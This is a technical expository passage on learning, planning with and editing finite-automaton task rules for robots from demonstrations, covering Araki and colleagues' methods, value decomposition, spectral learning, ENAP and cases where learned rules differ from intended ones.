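Each sweep updates every pair of location and automaton state, so the work per sweep grows with the number of locations times the number of automaton states. The kitchen has 256 pairs. The domain with four keys has 108 cells, and its formula translates into an automaton with 33 states, which would make 3,564 pairs. But the layout of the rooms forces the agent to collect the keys in one order, so it visits only six of these states. The learned table covers those six plus the trap state, which makes 756 pairs.

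Longer routes also need more sweeps. In the three-cell example, value takes four sweeps to reach the start, one for the goal's reward and one for each of the three moves on the route. Tasks with several stages have longer routes, and the agent may cross the same grid many times. Halving the width of the cells quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of moves, so planning takes about eight times as much work.

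The convolution also assumes a grid on which movement follows the same local pattern everywhere. Tamar and colleagues showed that their network can plan on other discrete structures, such as a graph of linked pages, and Araki and colleagues say that theirs extends to any discrete environment given more computing power. Continuous spaces are harder because the designer must first divide them into cells. An arm with six joints and 20 positions per joint has 64 million configurations, and that number is then multiplied by the number of automaton states. In their lunchbox experiments on a real arm, Araki and colleagues planned over a flat grid of 18 by 7 cells and used standard motion-planning software for the joints. In their 2019 paper, they list the "poor scaling of computation with state and action space size" as a problem for future work.

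Training is slower than planning because the agent has to plan repeatedly while it fits its model. Training with the 2020 method, which also infers the automaton, took from about 1.4 hours in the simplest domain to about 7.5 days in the most complicated. An operator who edits the table afterwards only has to repeat the planning.

The Logical Options Framework of Araki and colleagues plans with whole skills instead of single moves, so the planner needs values only for the agent's current position and the places where skills end. In a lunchbox task with four skills, this reduces the number of locations per automaton state from 126 to 5. The agent still has to learn the skills, and the planner still has to cover every automaton state.

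The automaton's size can be the larger problem. To visit $N$ places in a fixed order, an agent only needs to remember how far it has got, which takes about $N+1$ states. If it can visit them in any order, it has to remember which ones it has already visited, and there are $2^N$ possibilities, or more than a million for 20 places.

### Splitting a task into linked subproblems

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) plan without the automaton in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*. Their method takes a temporal logic formula written by a designer and splits the planning problem into a graph of smaller ones. It scores a run by its best moment when the task is to reach a target and by its worst moment when the task is to avoid an obstacle, rather than by adding up rewards over time. A run satisfies the formula if its score is zero or more.

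Taking the smaller of two separate problems' scores can overestimate how well an agent can solve both together. For instance, an agent may be able to reach a target or avoid an obstacle, but not both, if the only path to the target crosses the obstacle. Sharpless and colleagues prove which ways of splitting a combined problem into separate ones give the exact score.

For "$a$, then $b$", the method works backwards. It first computes how well the agent can reach $b$ from every location. It then defines a new target, the places where $a$ is true and from which the agent can still reach $b$, and computes how well the agent can reach that. Both problems have the same form, with the update

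$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\min\{r(s),q(s)\}+\gamma\min\{\max\{r(s),V^+(s)\},\,q(s)\}$$

where $r$ is at least zero on the target, $q$ is at least zero wherever the agent is safe, and $V^+(s)$ is the best value among the locations that the agent can reach in one move.

In the same three-cell example, suppose a target scores 1 where its proposition is true and −1 elsewhere, every cell is safe with $q=1$, and $\gamma=0.9$. For reaching $b$, the three cells have values 0.62, 0.8 and 1. The new target scores 0.62 at cell 1, the smaller of 1 and 0.62. With that target, moving left from the start leads to a cell with value 0.62 and moving right leads to one with value 0.31, so the agent goes left, as it did before.

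Without the discount, both directions would be worth exactly 1, because the agent can still finish after a detour. An agent that only looks for the highest value could then walk between cells 2 and 3 forever without its value ever dropping. To get from values to actions, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the values to cover the history of a run, so that the agent can switch at the right moment from the value of the whole task to the value of what remains. Sharpless and colleagues also have their agent track its place in the graph and move on when it has completed a subproblem, so the agent still needs the memory that the automaton state used to provide.

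The graph can be large. For $N$ targets in any order, it has $2^N-1$ values, and Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that automata grow in the same way. For targets in a fixed order, their method reliably completed chains of up to 128 in a simple simulation, well beyond the methods they compared it with. An automaton for such a chain would also be small, so its size does not explain the difference. They suggest that an agent learning by trial and error almost never completes a long chain by chance, whereas splitting the task gives it something to learn from in every subproblem.

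The method also uses two neural networks instead of a grid. One represents all the values and the other all the policies, with a label as input to select the subproblem. Sharpless and colleagues used it for simulated tasks with 18 to 39 dimensions, and for real drones working with a four-legged robot.

An operator can read the formula, but the evidence that they can edit it is weaker than for the transition table. On a small grid with known movements, the planner can solve the whole graph directly, so the operator could change the formula and recompute, much as with a table. The neural version's networks learn the subproblems of one particular formula. If someone replaces the first target in "$a$, then $b$, then $c$", the values for "$b$, then $c$" remain correct, but the agent has to practise the new first stage. The experiments measure success on the formulas used in training and do not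 test edited ones. The neural version is not "manipulable" under the 2019 definition, which excludes relearning.

The exact splits also depend on conditions that an edit could break. They hold when each action has only one possible outcome, but under randomness the equalities become inequalities. Logical value iteration averages over outcomes, so it can plan with a learned entry of 0.1 for running a red light. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) solves a sequence of targets backwards from the last one, but only if the constraints do not become stricter after the agent reaches the first target. A truck that must keep out of residential zones only after loading hazardous waste does not meet this condition. An automaton can represent the truck's rule with one entry, which sends it from the "loaded" state to the trap state if it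 enters a residential zone.

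## Learning the rules from demonstrations

A demonstration records where the expert went and what they did there, but not which stage of the task they were in. The transition table describes how those stages follow one another, so an agent needs the stages to learn the table. In 2019, Araki and colleagues told the agent the current stage at every step of training, but in 2020 they had it infer the stages.

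### Demonstrations with labelled stages

Each step of a 2019 demonstration consists of a location $s_t$, the proposition $M(s_t)$ that is true there, the expert's action $a_t$ and the current automaton state $f_t$. Training minimises two losses:

$$-\log TM(f_{t+1}\mid f_t,M(s_t))\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,f_t)$$

The first loss penalises the transition table for wrongly predicting the next automaton state. The second penalises the planner for wrongly predicting the expert's next action, and is used to fit the rewards and movements.

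With labels, learning the table is close to counting. If the expert in the kitchen passes the milk 40 times while the label is $S_0$, and the next label is always $S_1$, the first loss is lowest when the table gives this transition a probability of 1.

The labels come from what Araki and colleagues call a logic oracle, which the agent can query for its current automaton state during training but not afterwards. They argue that such an oracle is feasible because the current state is often easier to specify than the whole table. For example, a self-driving car can use GPS to check whether it is at home or at school.

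This works when the state is visible in the current situation, but the agent's location doesn't show whether it has already fetched the milk. Someone who labels the kitchen recordings has to decide that reaching the milk starts a new stage and that reaching the cereal too early does not, and these decisions already make up the table. The labels also fix the number of states, so if the labeller overlooks a stage, the agent has no state for it. In the experiments, the oracle was itself an automaton attached to the environment. Araki and colleagues conceded in 2020 that requiring labels is "almost equivalent to requiring the user to know the automaton ahead of time".

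### Automaton states as hidden variables

The 2020 method uses only locations, actions and the map of propositions. It treats the automaton state as a hidden variable, something that influences what the expert does but that nobody observes. The model describes how a demonstration could have come about:

1. Draw the number of automaton states, $F$.
2. Draw a transition table and a reward for each automaton state.
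3. Compute a policy from them with logical value iteration.
4. At every step, draw an action from the policy for the current location and hidden state, move, look up the proposition at the new location, and draw the next hidden state from the table.

Learning works backwards from the demonstrations $D$ to the unknowns. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(F,TM,R\mid D)\;\propto\;p(F)\,p(TM\mid F)\,p(R\mid F)\prod_i p(d_i\mid TM,R)$$

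where $d_i$ is one demonstration. The first three factors are priors, which express what the designer considers plausible before seeing any data. The last factor measures how well a candidate table explains the recorded movements, summed over every sequence of hidden states that could lie behind them.

In the row of three cells, the expert's movements are more probable under one table than another. The agent starts in the middle, with $a$ to the left and $b$ to the right, and the expert goes left, then right, then right again. Suppose the policy turns action values into probabilities with a softmax, as the 2019 network does. Under the rule "$a$, then $b$", moving left from the start is worth 7.29 and moving right 5.90, so the first step has a probability of 0.80. The second step is forced and the third has a probability of 0.85, so the whole demonstration has a probability of 0.68. Under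 the rule "$b$, then $a$", the first step has a probability of only 0.20 and the third 0.80, so the whole demonstration has a probability of 0.16. The demonstration is therefore about 4 times as probable under the first rule, and ten like it are almost two million times as probable.

A real search has far more candidates. Araki and colleagues consider automata with between 4 and $2P$ states for $P$ propositions. The upper limit amounts to assuming that each proposition causes at most two transitions to distinct states. With the four propositions "milk", "cereal", "obstacle" and "nothing", the largest automaton has 8 states, and its table has 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 probabilities.

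Scoring every such table is infeasible, so the method uses variational inference. It approximates the exact distribution over tables with a simpler distribution $q$, adjusting the parameters of $q$ to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how much they differ. Training is slow because scoring a table requires planning with it. At the end, the method keeps the most probable number of states and the corresponding table.

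For each state and proposition, $q$ contains a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. Its parameters behave like counts. In an example with four possible next states, each state's parameter starts at 0.5. If the hidden states were visible, 40 transitions to $S_1$ would raise its parameter to 40.5, and the estimated probability of $S_1$ would be 40.5/42, or 0.96. If a state and proposition never occur together in the data, all four parameters stay at 0.5. Araki and colleagues plot these parameters instead of the probabilities, so a reader can see the model's estimate of where each transition leads and how certain that estimate is.

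### What the designer still supplies

Although the method no longer uses the labels, the designer still supplies the map of propositions, the available actions, the effect of each action and the discount factor. The 2019 network, by contrast, had to learn the effects of actions. The method also assumes that sensors report the agent's location perfectly and that exactly one proposition is true in each cell.

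Further assumptions concern the automaton. It has one initial state, one goal state and one trap state, and the priors favour tables in which

- the agent stays in the goal state or the trap state once it is there;
- obstacles lead to the trap state;
- empty cells leave the automaton state unchanged;
- each state and proposition lead to a single next state, with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The reward priors make the goal state good and the trap state bad. Enough data could overrule all of these preferences, but the initial and final states are fixed.

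In the grid world with the rule "$a$, then $b$, and avoid $o$", the table has eight entries, excluding the goal and trap states, because it specifies what each of four propositions does in $S_0$ and $S_1$. The priors already favour the right answer for four of these, the entries for obstacles and empty cells. The agent still has to learn how many states there are and what $a$ and $b$ do in each. In the lunchbox task, the same priors cover 8 of 24 entries.

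### Counting states from strings

Variational inference improves a guess step by step and can get stuck at a poor one. To start it near a good answer, Araki and colleagues first estimate the automaton with spectral learning, which uses only the order of propositions.

Each demonstration becomes a string with one letter per step, where $e$ stands for an empty cell. The string $eaeb$ means an empty cell, the milk, another empty cell and then the cereal. The probabilities of all strings go into a Hankel matrix, which has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the probability of the string made by joining that row's beginning to that column's ending.

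Take an expert who starts next to the milk, so that every string begins with $a$. Half of the strings are $ab$, a quarter are $aeb$, an eighth are $aeeb$, and so on. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Beginning | no ending | ending $b$ | ending $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $ae$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $ab$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The row for $ae$ is half the row for $a$, so the same endings can follow either beginning in the same proportions, and both leave the expert at the same stage of the task. No other row is a combination of the rest. The matrix therefore has three independent rows, which makes its rank 3. They correspond to the stages "milk still to come", "cereal still to come" and "done".

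Recorded frequencies are noisy, so no row is an exact multiple of another. In an example that Araki and colleagues give, 9 of 100 demonstrations produce the string $eaeb$ and 8 produce $eaeeb$. They therefore look for an approximate factorisation $H\approx WP$, in which $W$ has $m$ columns and $P$ has $m$ rows, and repeat this for different values of $m$. In every domain they tested, the error fell by one or two orders of magnitude when $m$ reached the true number of states. If $c_m$ is the error with $m$ states, the prior score for that number is

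$$-\log\frac{c_m}{c_{m-1}}$$

A hundredfold drop in the error has a score of 4.6, and no improvement has a score of 0.

The factorisation also gives a first guess at the transitions. For a proposition $\sigma$, the transition weight matrix is $M_\sigma=W^{+}H_\sigma P^{+}$, where $H_\sigma$ contains the probabilities of strings with $\sigma$ between the beginning and the ending, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse.

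These weights are not yet a transition table, because each one combines how often an event occurs with what it does. In the example, an extra $e$ after the milk halves the probability of every ending, so the weight for staying in $S_1$ at an empty cell is 1/2. The transition table should have a 1 there, because an empty cell never changes the stage. Araki and colleagues note that the weights need not add up to one, and use them only as a prior.

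### Learning what the expert avoids

More seriously, spectral learning can learn nothing about $o$ from a careful expert, who never touches an obstacle and so never produces a string containing $o$. The matrix above has rank 3, although the full automaton has a fourth state, the trap.

The expert's movements can supply the missing evidence. Suppose a wall three cells wide stands between the expert and the goal, and the expert can also move diagonally. Going through the wall would take two moves, and going around it takes four. If obstacles did nothing, the best plan would go straight through, so the expert's detour is more probable under a table in which obstacles lead to the trap state than under one in which they are harmless. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and planning with logical automata*, name this use of the expert's movements as an advantage over methods that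 use only the sequence of propositions.

The evidence is weaker when the obstacle is small. A single cell between the expert and the goal doesn't lengthen the route, because going around it diagonally takes two moves, the same as going straight. The only evidence is then that the expert never chooses one of several equally short routes. The demonstrations provide no evidence of an obstacle that was never near the expert's route.

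A detour is also evidence of a rule only if the expert would otherwise take the shortest path. People take detours for other reasons, so an agent that assumes efficient movement could mistake a driver's preference for one street for a rule against the shorter one.

It is hard to tell how much the detours contributed in these experiments, because the prior already favours obstacles that lead to the trap state. Araki and colleagues report no run without that prior. A fairer test would use an object that the experts avoid but the designer has not marked as an obstacle.

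### Results in seven simulated domains

In 2021, Araki and colleagues tested the method in seven domains. Three are 8-by-8 grids with two, three or four goals in a fixed order. The others are the lunchbox, the locked cabinet, the driving domain and the "dungeon" with four keys and four doors. They compared the method with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next but has no explicit automaton. A run counts as a success if it satisfies the whole rule.

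| Domain | Demonstrations, automaton method | Test success | Demonstrations, LSTM | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals | 500 | 99.97% | 15,000 | 64.00% |
| Three goals | 600 | 99.33% | 10,000 | 98.90% |
| Four goals | 500 | 99.99% | 10,000 | 98.55% |
| Lunchbox | 500 | 99.94% | 9,000 | 82.44% |
| Cabinet | 550 | 100% | 6,000 | 89.58% |
| Driving | 500 | 100% | 6,000 | 58.60% |
| Dungeon | 800 | 100% | 6,000 | 0% |

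Of the three grid worlds, the LSTM did worst in the one with the fewest goals. Araki and colleagues attribute this to that world having more randomly placed obstacles, which the LSTM struggled to avoid. It succeeded there in 88.80% of the training environments but only 64.00% of new ones, so much of the problem was generalisation. In the driving domain, it succeeded in only 58.54% of the training environments, and in the dungeon in none, so in these two domains it had not even learned the recorded tasks.

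Araki and colleagues say their method needs less data because it can use the spectral prior and, once it has the right rules, can plan in a layout it has never seen. The designer also specified how movement works and what obstacles and empty cells probably do. The table therefore compares two methods with different amounts of built-in knowledge and does not isolate the benefit of learning an automaton.

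The lunchbox result is better than the 83.20% from 2019, when problems with the learned movements or rewards probably caused the failures. In the later method, the designer supplies the movements and the reward depends on the automaton state, which may explain the improvement.

A model trained on simulated data also controlled a real robot arm. The arm succeeded in all 20 attempts at packing the lunchbox and all 20 at opening the cabinet. A motion capture system tracked the hand and the objects, which provided nearly the perfect sensing the method assumes.

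The simulated experts were also ideal. Araki and colleagues wrote each task as a formula, translated it into an automaton, and computed the shortest path through the product of the automaton and the map. The learner never saw the formulas, but its model had the same form as the process that produced its data, with a small automaton, a known grid and an efficient planner. Human demonstrations would include hesitation and pointless steps, and would reflect rules that depend on something outside the list of propositions. The experiments in the seven domains do not show how well the method handles these.

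The dungeon took the longest to train, about 7.5 days on one consumer graphics card. The agent can succeed in a domain without learning the intended rules, as it did in the driving domain and the dungeon. Araki and colleagues note that the classical theorems on when a learner can identify an automaton do not immediately apply to their setting.

### Inferring a formula instead of a table

Another way to learn rules is to search among temporal logic formulas. An MIT group including Ankit Shah and Julie Shah proposed a Bayesian method for this in 2018, and *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath et al., 2021) describes a later version. The inferred rules were over 90% similar to the true ones, both in a synthetic domain and in a task where people set a real dinner table.

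The search does not cover all formulas. As *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) explains, every candidate has the form

$$\varphi=\varphi_{\text{global}}\land\varphi_{\text{eventual}}\land\varphi_{\text{order}}$$

The three parts specify what must hold throughout, what must happen at some point, and which events must come before others. Each part can contain several clauses, such as "the fork is eventually on the table" or "the plate comes before the bowl".

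Many formulas fit the same demonstrations, and a formula without any clauses fits everything. The method therefore prefers the strictest formula that the demonstrations satisfy. A formula with $N$ clauses allows $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, and all the clauses are true in only one of them. If every combination is equally likely by chance, each additional clause that fits the data makes a chance match half as likely and so doubles the likelihood of the formula.

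This preference can lead the learner to mistake a habit for a rule. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) discusses a teacher who always places the dishes before the cutlery. This order could be a social convention or a coincidence. A teacher who is equally likely to choose either order would put the dishes first in all of five demonstrations about 3% of the time. But someone who is right-handed or stands next to the dishes could put them first every time without following any rule.

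Shah and colleagues assign a probability to each of several formulas and plan with the whole distribution. For example, an agent that is unsure whether the dishes must be placed first can place them first, which satisfies both possible rules. The 2020 method of Araki and colleagues also computes a distribution, but it plans with a single table of fractions, which it treats as probabilities of moving between states. These fractions cannot represent uncertainty such as whether a rule holds everywhere or nowhere.

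The two approaches also treat avoidance differently. Shah and colleagues' method uses which propositions were true and when, but not the route between them. Because it favors strict formulas, it would tend to add "never touch the vase" whenever nobody touched it, whether or not it was in the way. Detours in the route can help distinguish these cases.

Araki, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Policies by Learning Rules*, replaced tables with formulas in a method called HILO. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Plan by Learning Rules*, Araki infers a distribution over temporal logic formulas from an environment and a set of expert trajectories. This uses evidence from the experts' movements, which the earlier formula method ignores. A formula can also be easier to read than a table with a separate entry for every state and proposition. But a method that searches a limited family of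 formulas can find only the rules in that family, whereas a table can represent any automaton of the right size.

### Automata from camera images

All of these methods start from propositions that a person chose. A robot with a camera records images and joint positions, and someone has to decide which events in them to name. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this step in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*. Their method, ENAP, finds its own symbols in the recordings and builds an automaton from them.

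First, a neural network turns each camera image and robot pose into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar lists. Each cluster becomes a symbol. A recurrent network then summarises the symbols and actions so far. It is trained to change the summary when the symbol changes and to keep it similar otherwise.

The automaton comes from an extension of the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. In the original algorithm, a teacher answers questions about what follows a given sequence of inputs and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Pan and colleagues work from recordings, so they can't ask new questions and instead search the recordings for answers. They start with one state and look up every moment with a similar history. If the next moment resembles no known state, they add it as a new one. They then check the automaton against test recordings. Where it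 doesn't account for what the expert did, they add the unexplained histories as states and repeat the process.

They illustrate this on a 4 by 4 grid with two recorded routes to a goal. The routes share their first cells, separate at cell 9 and meet again at cell 14. After four rounds, the automaton has a branch where the routes separate and a single state where they meet.

To control the robot, ENAP looks up the average action that the expert took in the current automaton state with the current symbol. A second neural network adds a correction:

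$$\hat a_t=a^{\text{base}}_t+\pi_\psi\big(q_t,\phi(o_t),a^{\text{base}}_t\big)$$

Here $a^{\text{base}}_t$ is the average action, $q_t$ is the automaton state, and $\phi(o_t)$ is the encoded observation. Training alternates between rebuilding the automaton and improving the networks, because the clustering step prevents training both at once.

Pan and colleagues used about 400 demonstrations for each simulated task and about 25 for each real one. In simulation, ENAP stacked two cubes in 76.0% of runs and inserted a peg in 63.2%. The strongest competing imitation learner, a mixture of Gaussian distributions, had success rates of 73.6% and 53.1%. The two methods' reported margins, about two percentage points each, overlap for cube stacking. The large robot model π0 had success rates of 73.4% and 51.6%, with over 3 billion parameters compared with ENAP's 23 million.

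The differences were larger on a real robot arm, where ENAP was compared with π0.5, a successor of π0 that Pan and colleagues fine-tuned for the tasks. ENAP scored 88% to π0.5's 59% for stacking Lego bricks, 94% to 76% for sorting cans, and 94% to 65% for moving a clothes hanger. All six percentages are rounded multiples of 1/17, which suggests 17 trials per task. If so, the gap in the can task was three trials.

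The method can also extract an automaton from an already trained robot model. This raised the completion rate from 90.6% to 96.8% in a simulated chain of five fixed steps, and from 15.9% to 28.2% in a harder task where the robot has to open a drawer before it can put a block inside.

An operator would find this automaton harder to read than a transition table with named propositions, because its symbols are clusters of images. A language model gives them names such as "Hold", based on typical images in each cluster. The automaton's structure also depends on the image encoder and on settings such as how similar two histories must be to count as one state, which Pan and colleagues list as a limitation. Two engineers using different encoders or settings could therefore get different automata from the same recordings, without either being wrong about the task.

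Pan and colleagues do not report a test in which someone edits the automaton, and ENAP's design gives reasons to doubt that edits would work as they do with logical value iteration. ENAP does not plan, so if an operator redirected a transition, the robot would still look up actions that the expert took under the old order of steps. The correcting network also receives the camera image directly. When a Lego brick can lie in either of two places, the automaton contains both branches, but the network's correction determines which one the robot takes. If an operator deleted a branch, the robot might still move towards the same brick, with no state in the automaton to describe what it is doing.

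Other recent methods rely more on vocabulary that people supply. Pan and colleagues classify two methods from 2025 as dependent on labels or prior symbols: one by Baert, Leroux and Simoens for learning probabilistic automata, and a latent automaton model called LATMOS. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) uses a mapping from observations to symbols to turn each recording into a symbolic demonstration. It generalises from these demonstrations to a symbolic high-level policy and trains a neural network on the original recordings to carry out the movements. An operator could read such a policy in terms of the chosen symbols, provided the mapping recognises them correctly in the robot's observations.

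## When the learned rules differ from the demonstrator's rules

Two automata can predict the same actions in every recorded run but different actions in situations that no recording contains. The difference then shows only when the map changes or an operator edits the table. Araki and colleagues found this in two of their domains, a dungeon with locked doors and a road with traffic lights. In both, the agent learned rules other than the intended ones and still succeeded in all 1,800 test runs.

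### Four keys in a fixed order

The intended rule in the dungeon is that the agent must reach the goal without going through any door before it has that door's key. The automaton for this rule has 33 states, made up of 32 that record which of the four keys the agent has (16 combinations) and whether it has visited the goal, plus a trap state. The demonstrations visit only six of these states, because the rooms force the expert to collect Keys A, D, B and C in that order.

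The 2019 and 2020 methods learned different tables from such runs. The 2019 method took its stage labels from the intended automaton, in which a new key changes the stage but an unlocked door does not. Its table has one stage for each key and one for the goal. The 2020 method had no labels and learned nine stages, one for every event on the route (go to Key A, then Door A, then Key D, then Door D, and so on). Araki and colleagues had expected "no door before its key", but they call the learned sequence "still a valid set of rules", which is true on this map.

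The 2020 method could not have found the intended automaton anyway. It allows at most two states per proposition, or 22 states for the dungeon's 11 propositions, and the intended automaton has more than that.

Araki and colleagues report no runs on altered dungeons, but their descriptions of the tables imply what would happen. If an open passage replaced Door A, the agent could still collect the keys and reach the goal under both the intended rule and the 2019 table, in which only keys change the stage. Under the 2020 table, the agent would get stuck after Key A, because the only event that would move it to the next stage could no longer happen. If Key D were instead next to Key A in the first room, the intended rule would let the agent take either key first. In the 2019 table, as Araki and colleagues describe it, taking Key D first leads to the trap state.

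The same edit can also have different effects on the learned and intended rules. If the lock on Door A breaks, an operator might want to let the agent through without the key. In the 2019 table, the operator would redirect the initial state's entry for Door A away from the trap. The agent would still fetch Key A first, because taking Key D in the initial state also leads to the trap. If the operator made this change throughout the intended automaton, the agent could go through the door, take Key D and come back for Key A later.

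### Entries for events that never happened

A transition table needs an entry for every combination of state and proposition, including those that never occur in the demonstrations. In the 2019 dungeon table, Araki and colleagues found unexpected values only in the entries for these unseen combinations. They explain that the network sets these entries to whatever values help reduce its loss.

An unused entry can affect the loss because the planner computes the value of the move that would use it. The expert's decision to avoid that move is more probable if the value is low, but many different entries can make it low. For example, when the agent needs Key B and reaches Door B without it, the 2019 table sends the agent back to the initial state, while the intended rule sends it to the trap. Either entry makes Door B unattractive, so the demonstrations give little reason to prefer one. With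 the 2019 entry, however, the planner treats breaking the rule as lost progress instead of a permanent penalty.

### Waiting for a green light

In the driving domain, the intended table has a state for normal driving, a less rewarding state for the left lane, and a state for waiting at a red light. A green light returns the car from waiting to normal driving. The 2020 method instead learned a table in which the car must pass a green light before it can finish. In that table, a red light only moves the car to a less rewarding copy of the initial state, and the left lane tends to do the same.

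The car still waits at red lights because the learned rules require it to pass a green light before finishing. Araki and colleagues call the error "an artifact of the domain", since the car always passes a green light before reaching its destination, so the demonstrations fit both "stop at red" and "collect a green light on the way".

The published description of this table implies several failures that the experiments did not test. On a road without traffic lights, the car could never complete its task. Because the reward depends only on the automaton state, driving to the destination would earn no more than driving anywhere else, as long as the car avoided obstacles and the left lane. On a road with two lights, the car would have met its requirement at the first green light, and nothing in the description would make it wait at the second.

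The obvious edit for red lights would not help much either. Araki and colleagues demonstrated a repair for drivers who run red lights in a table with a separate "red light" state, by making every red light lead there. In the table described here, the closest equivalent is to make every red light lead to the less rewarding copy of the initial state, which would discourage passing a red light but not forbid it. The operator could also send the car to the trap if it moves on from that state before the light turns green. But the left lane can lead to the same state, so the operator would first have to split the state in two. Otherwise, a car that had only changed lanes could end up in the trap too.

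### What examples can and cannot identify

More demonstrations of the same kind would not have corrected these tables. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a general version of this problem, in which a learner receives an endless list of sentences from an unknown language and revises its guess after each one. For a robot, a sentence is an allowed sequence of events, and the language is the set of all allowed sequences. Gold's results imply that no method can identify every language a finite automaton can describe if the learner sees only allowed sequences.

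For example, suppose the rule allows $b$ either after any number of empty cells or only up to an unknown limit $n$. If the learner settles on "any number" after seeing up to ten empty cells, it can never discover that the limit was ten, because every further example fits both rules. If it instead always guesses the smallest limit that fits the examples, it will never settle on a rule when there is no limit.

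Including sequences labeled as forbidden removes this obstacle in principle. But in 1978 Gold showed that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of allowed and forbidden sequences is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Angluin's L* algorithm avoids this difficulty by letting the learner question a teacher, who responds to a wrong automaton with a counterexample. The number of questions grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. In the dungeon, the teacher's answer to one question, "May the agent take Key D before Key A?", would rule out the fixed order.

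These results do not apply directly to Araki and colleagues' method. As they explain, the classical theorems concern whether a learner can identify the automaton behind a set of sentences, and how many queries it needs, whereas their method fits a distribution over automata to a fixed set of demonstrations. Their method cannot make queries, but it can learn from the expert's detours, which are not available to Gold's learner.

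Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) prove a theorem closer to this setting in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. Their learner is given the map and the probability that the expert takes each action in each place after each sequence of propositions. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different automaton states. For example, the expert's two different moves from the middle of the kitchen imply at least two states. A solver then searches for the smallest automaton in which the two sequences in every such pair lead to different states.

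The theorem shows that sequences of up to $|S|u^2$ steps are enough to learn an automaton that produces the same behaviour as the true one on the given map. Here $|S|$ is the number of locations and $u$ is the largest number of automaton states considered. For the kitchen's 64 cells and four states, the bound is 1,024 steps, though six to nine steps were enough for the successful examples in the paper. The learned automaton may differ from the true one, and the theorem does not cover other maps or edits.

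In one example, a robot has to stack blocks in arrangement $a$ and then $b$, without passing through $d$. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through $d$, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random and the learner cannot distinguish success from failure. The solver found more than 1,000 four-state automata that fit the expert's behavior. It also found a three-state automaton that fits, so choosing the smallest automaton that fits would give a wrong one.

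Araki and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming in advance that the goal is good and the trap is bad. In other respects, their learner has less information than Shehab and colleagues' learner. Shehab and colleagues assume complete knowledge of an expert that acts partly at random and so tries everything the map allows. Araki and colleagues' experts in the dungeon and on the road took shortest paths, and the learner saw only a few hundred of them.

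### Causal confusion

The green-light error is related to causal confusion, in which an imitator responds to something that accompanies the expert's reason for acting instead of the reason itself. De Haan and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2019. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the standard example, in which a driving policy sees a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the car brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the policy learns to brake when the indicator is already on. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to grasp a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl and still succeed in every training case.

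According to *GABRIL* (2025), de Haan and colleagues proposed interventions to force the policy to learn what causes the expert's actions. Later methods have tried other ways to make the policy ignore irrelevant inputs. *GABRIL* uses recordings of where people look, and adding these recordings also improved an earlier method that hides whole objects in the image during training. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns which parts of an encoded image should influence the action. Its policy outperformed both the baseline and a policy trained on randomised scenes. With every input switched on, its success rate fell to 2%, though this may be partly because the policy had little training in that condition. The encoded image has 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every possible selection.

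Choosing the right inputs would not be enough to fix the driving table. Drivers do look at traffic lights, and the rule does depend on green lights, but the agent has learned the wrong role for them. A transition table at least shows that role, whereas in the brake and cup examples the mistake is somewhere in a network's weights.

### Finding the wrong entries

One remedy is to show how certain the model is of each entry, as the plots of the 2020 tables already do. *Additional Investigations of Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) explains that a column stays mostly white when the model is uncertain, perhaps because the transition never occurs in the data. In the dungeon's initial state, most columns are blank, and the only clear entries are for obstacles, empty cells and Key A. An operator can see that the agent has learned nothing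 about taking another key first. The 2019 table does not show uncertainty, so its entry for Door B looks as definite as any other.

This plot is much less useful for the green light. Every recorded drive passes one, so the model has plenty of data for that transition. The plot cannot show that the model has learned the wrong role for the event, or that a quite different table would explain the drives equally well.

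Tests can expose such an error if the test maps break the pattern in the demonstrations. Araki and colleagues placed obstacles and other objects at random, but their cars still always passed a green light before the destination. More maps of that kind could not have revealed the problem, but a single road without lights would. When an operator has two candidate automata, a computer can search for differences between them. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that if two reward machines differ on any sequence of events that is possible on a map, they differ on one within a known length. A program can therefore run both automata side by side and check every combination of location and states. For the intended dungeon rule and the 2020 table, which has 11 states including the goal and the trap, that is 108 × 33 × 11, or 39,204 combinations.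 The search covers one map at a time, so someone still has to think of replacing Door A with an open passage. It also requires a second candidate, such as a formula for the rule the operator expected.

The learner can also ask the expert. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner requests extensions of particular trajectories, so it needs less data than if it collected all sequences up to a fixed length. It also has to discover which locations count as the same event, a mapping that Araki and colleagues supply. The evidence so far comes from grid worlds. A person can easily answer questions about single cases, such as "May the car finish without passing a green light?" But L* also needs someone to judge whether a whole proposed automaton is correct, which requires the expert to read the table and notice any errors.

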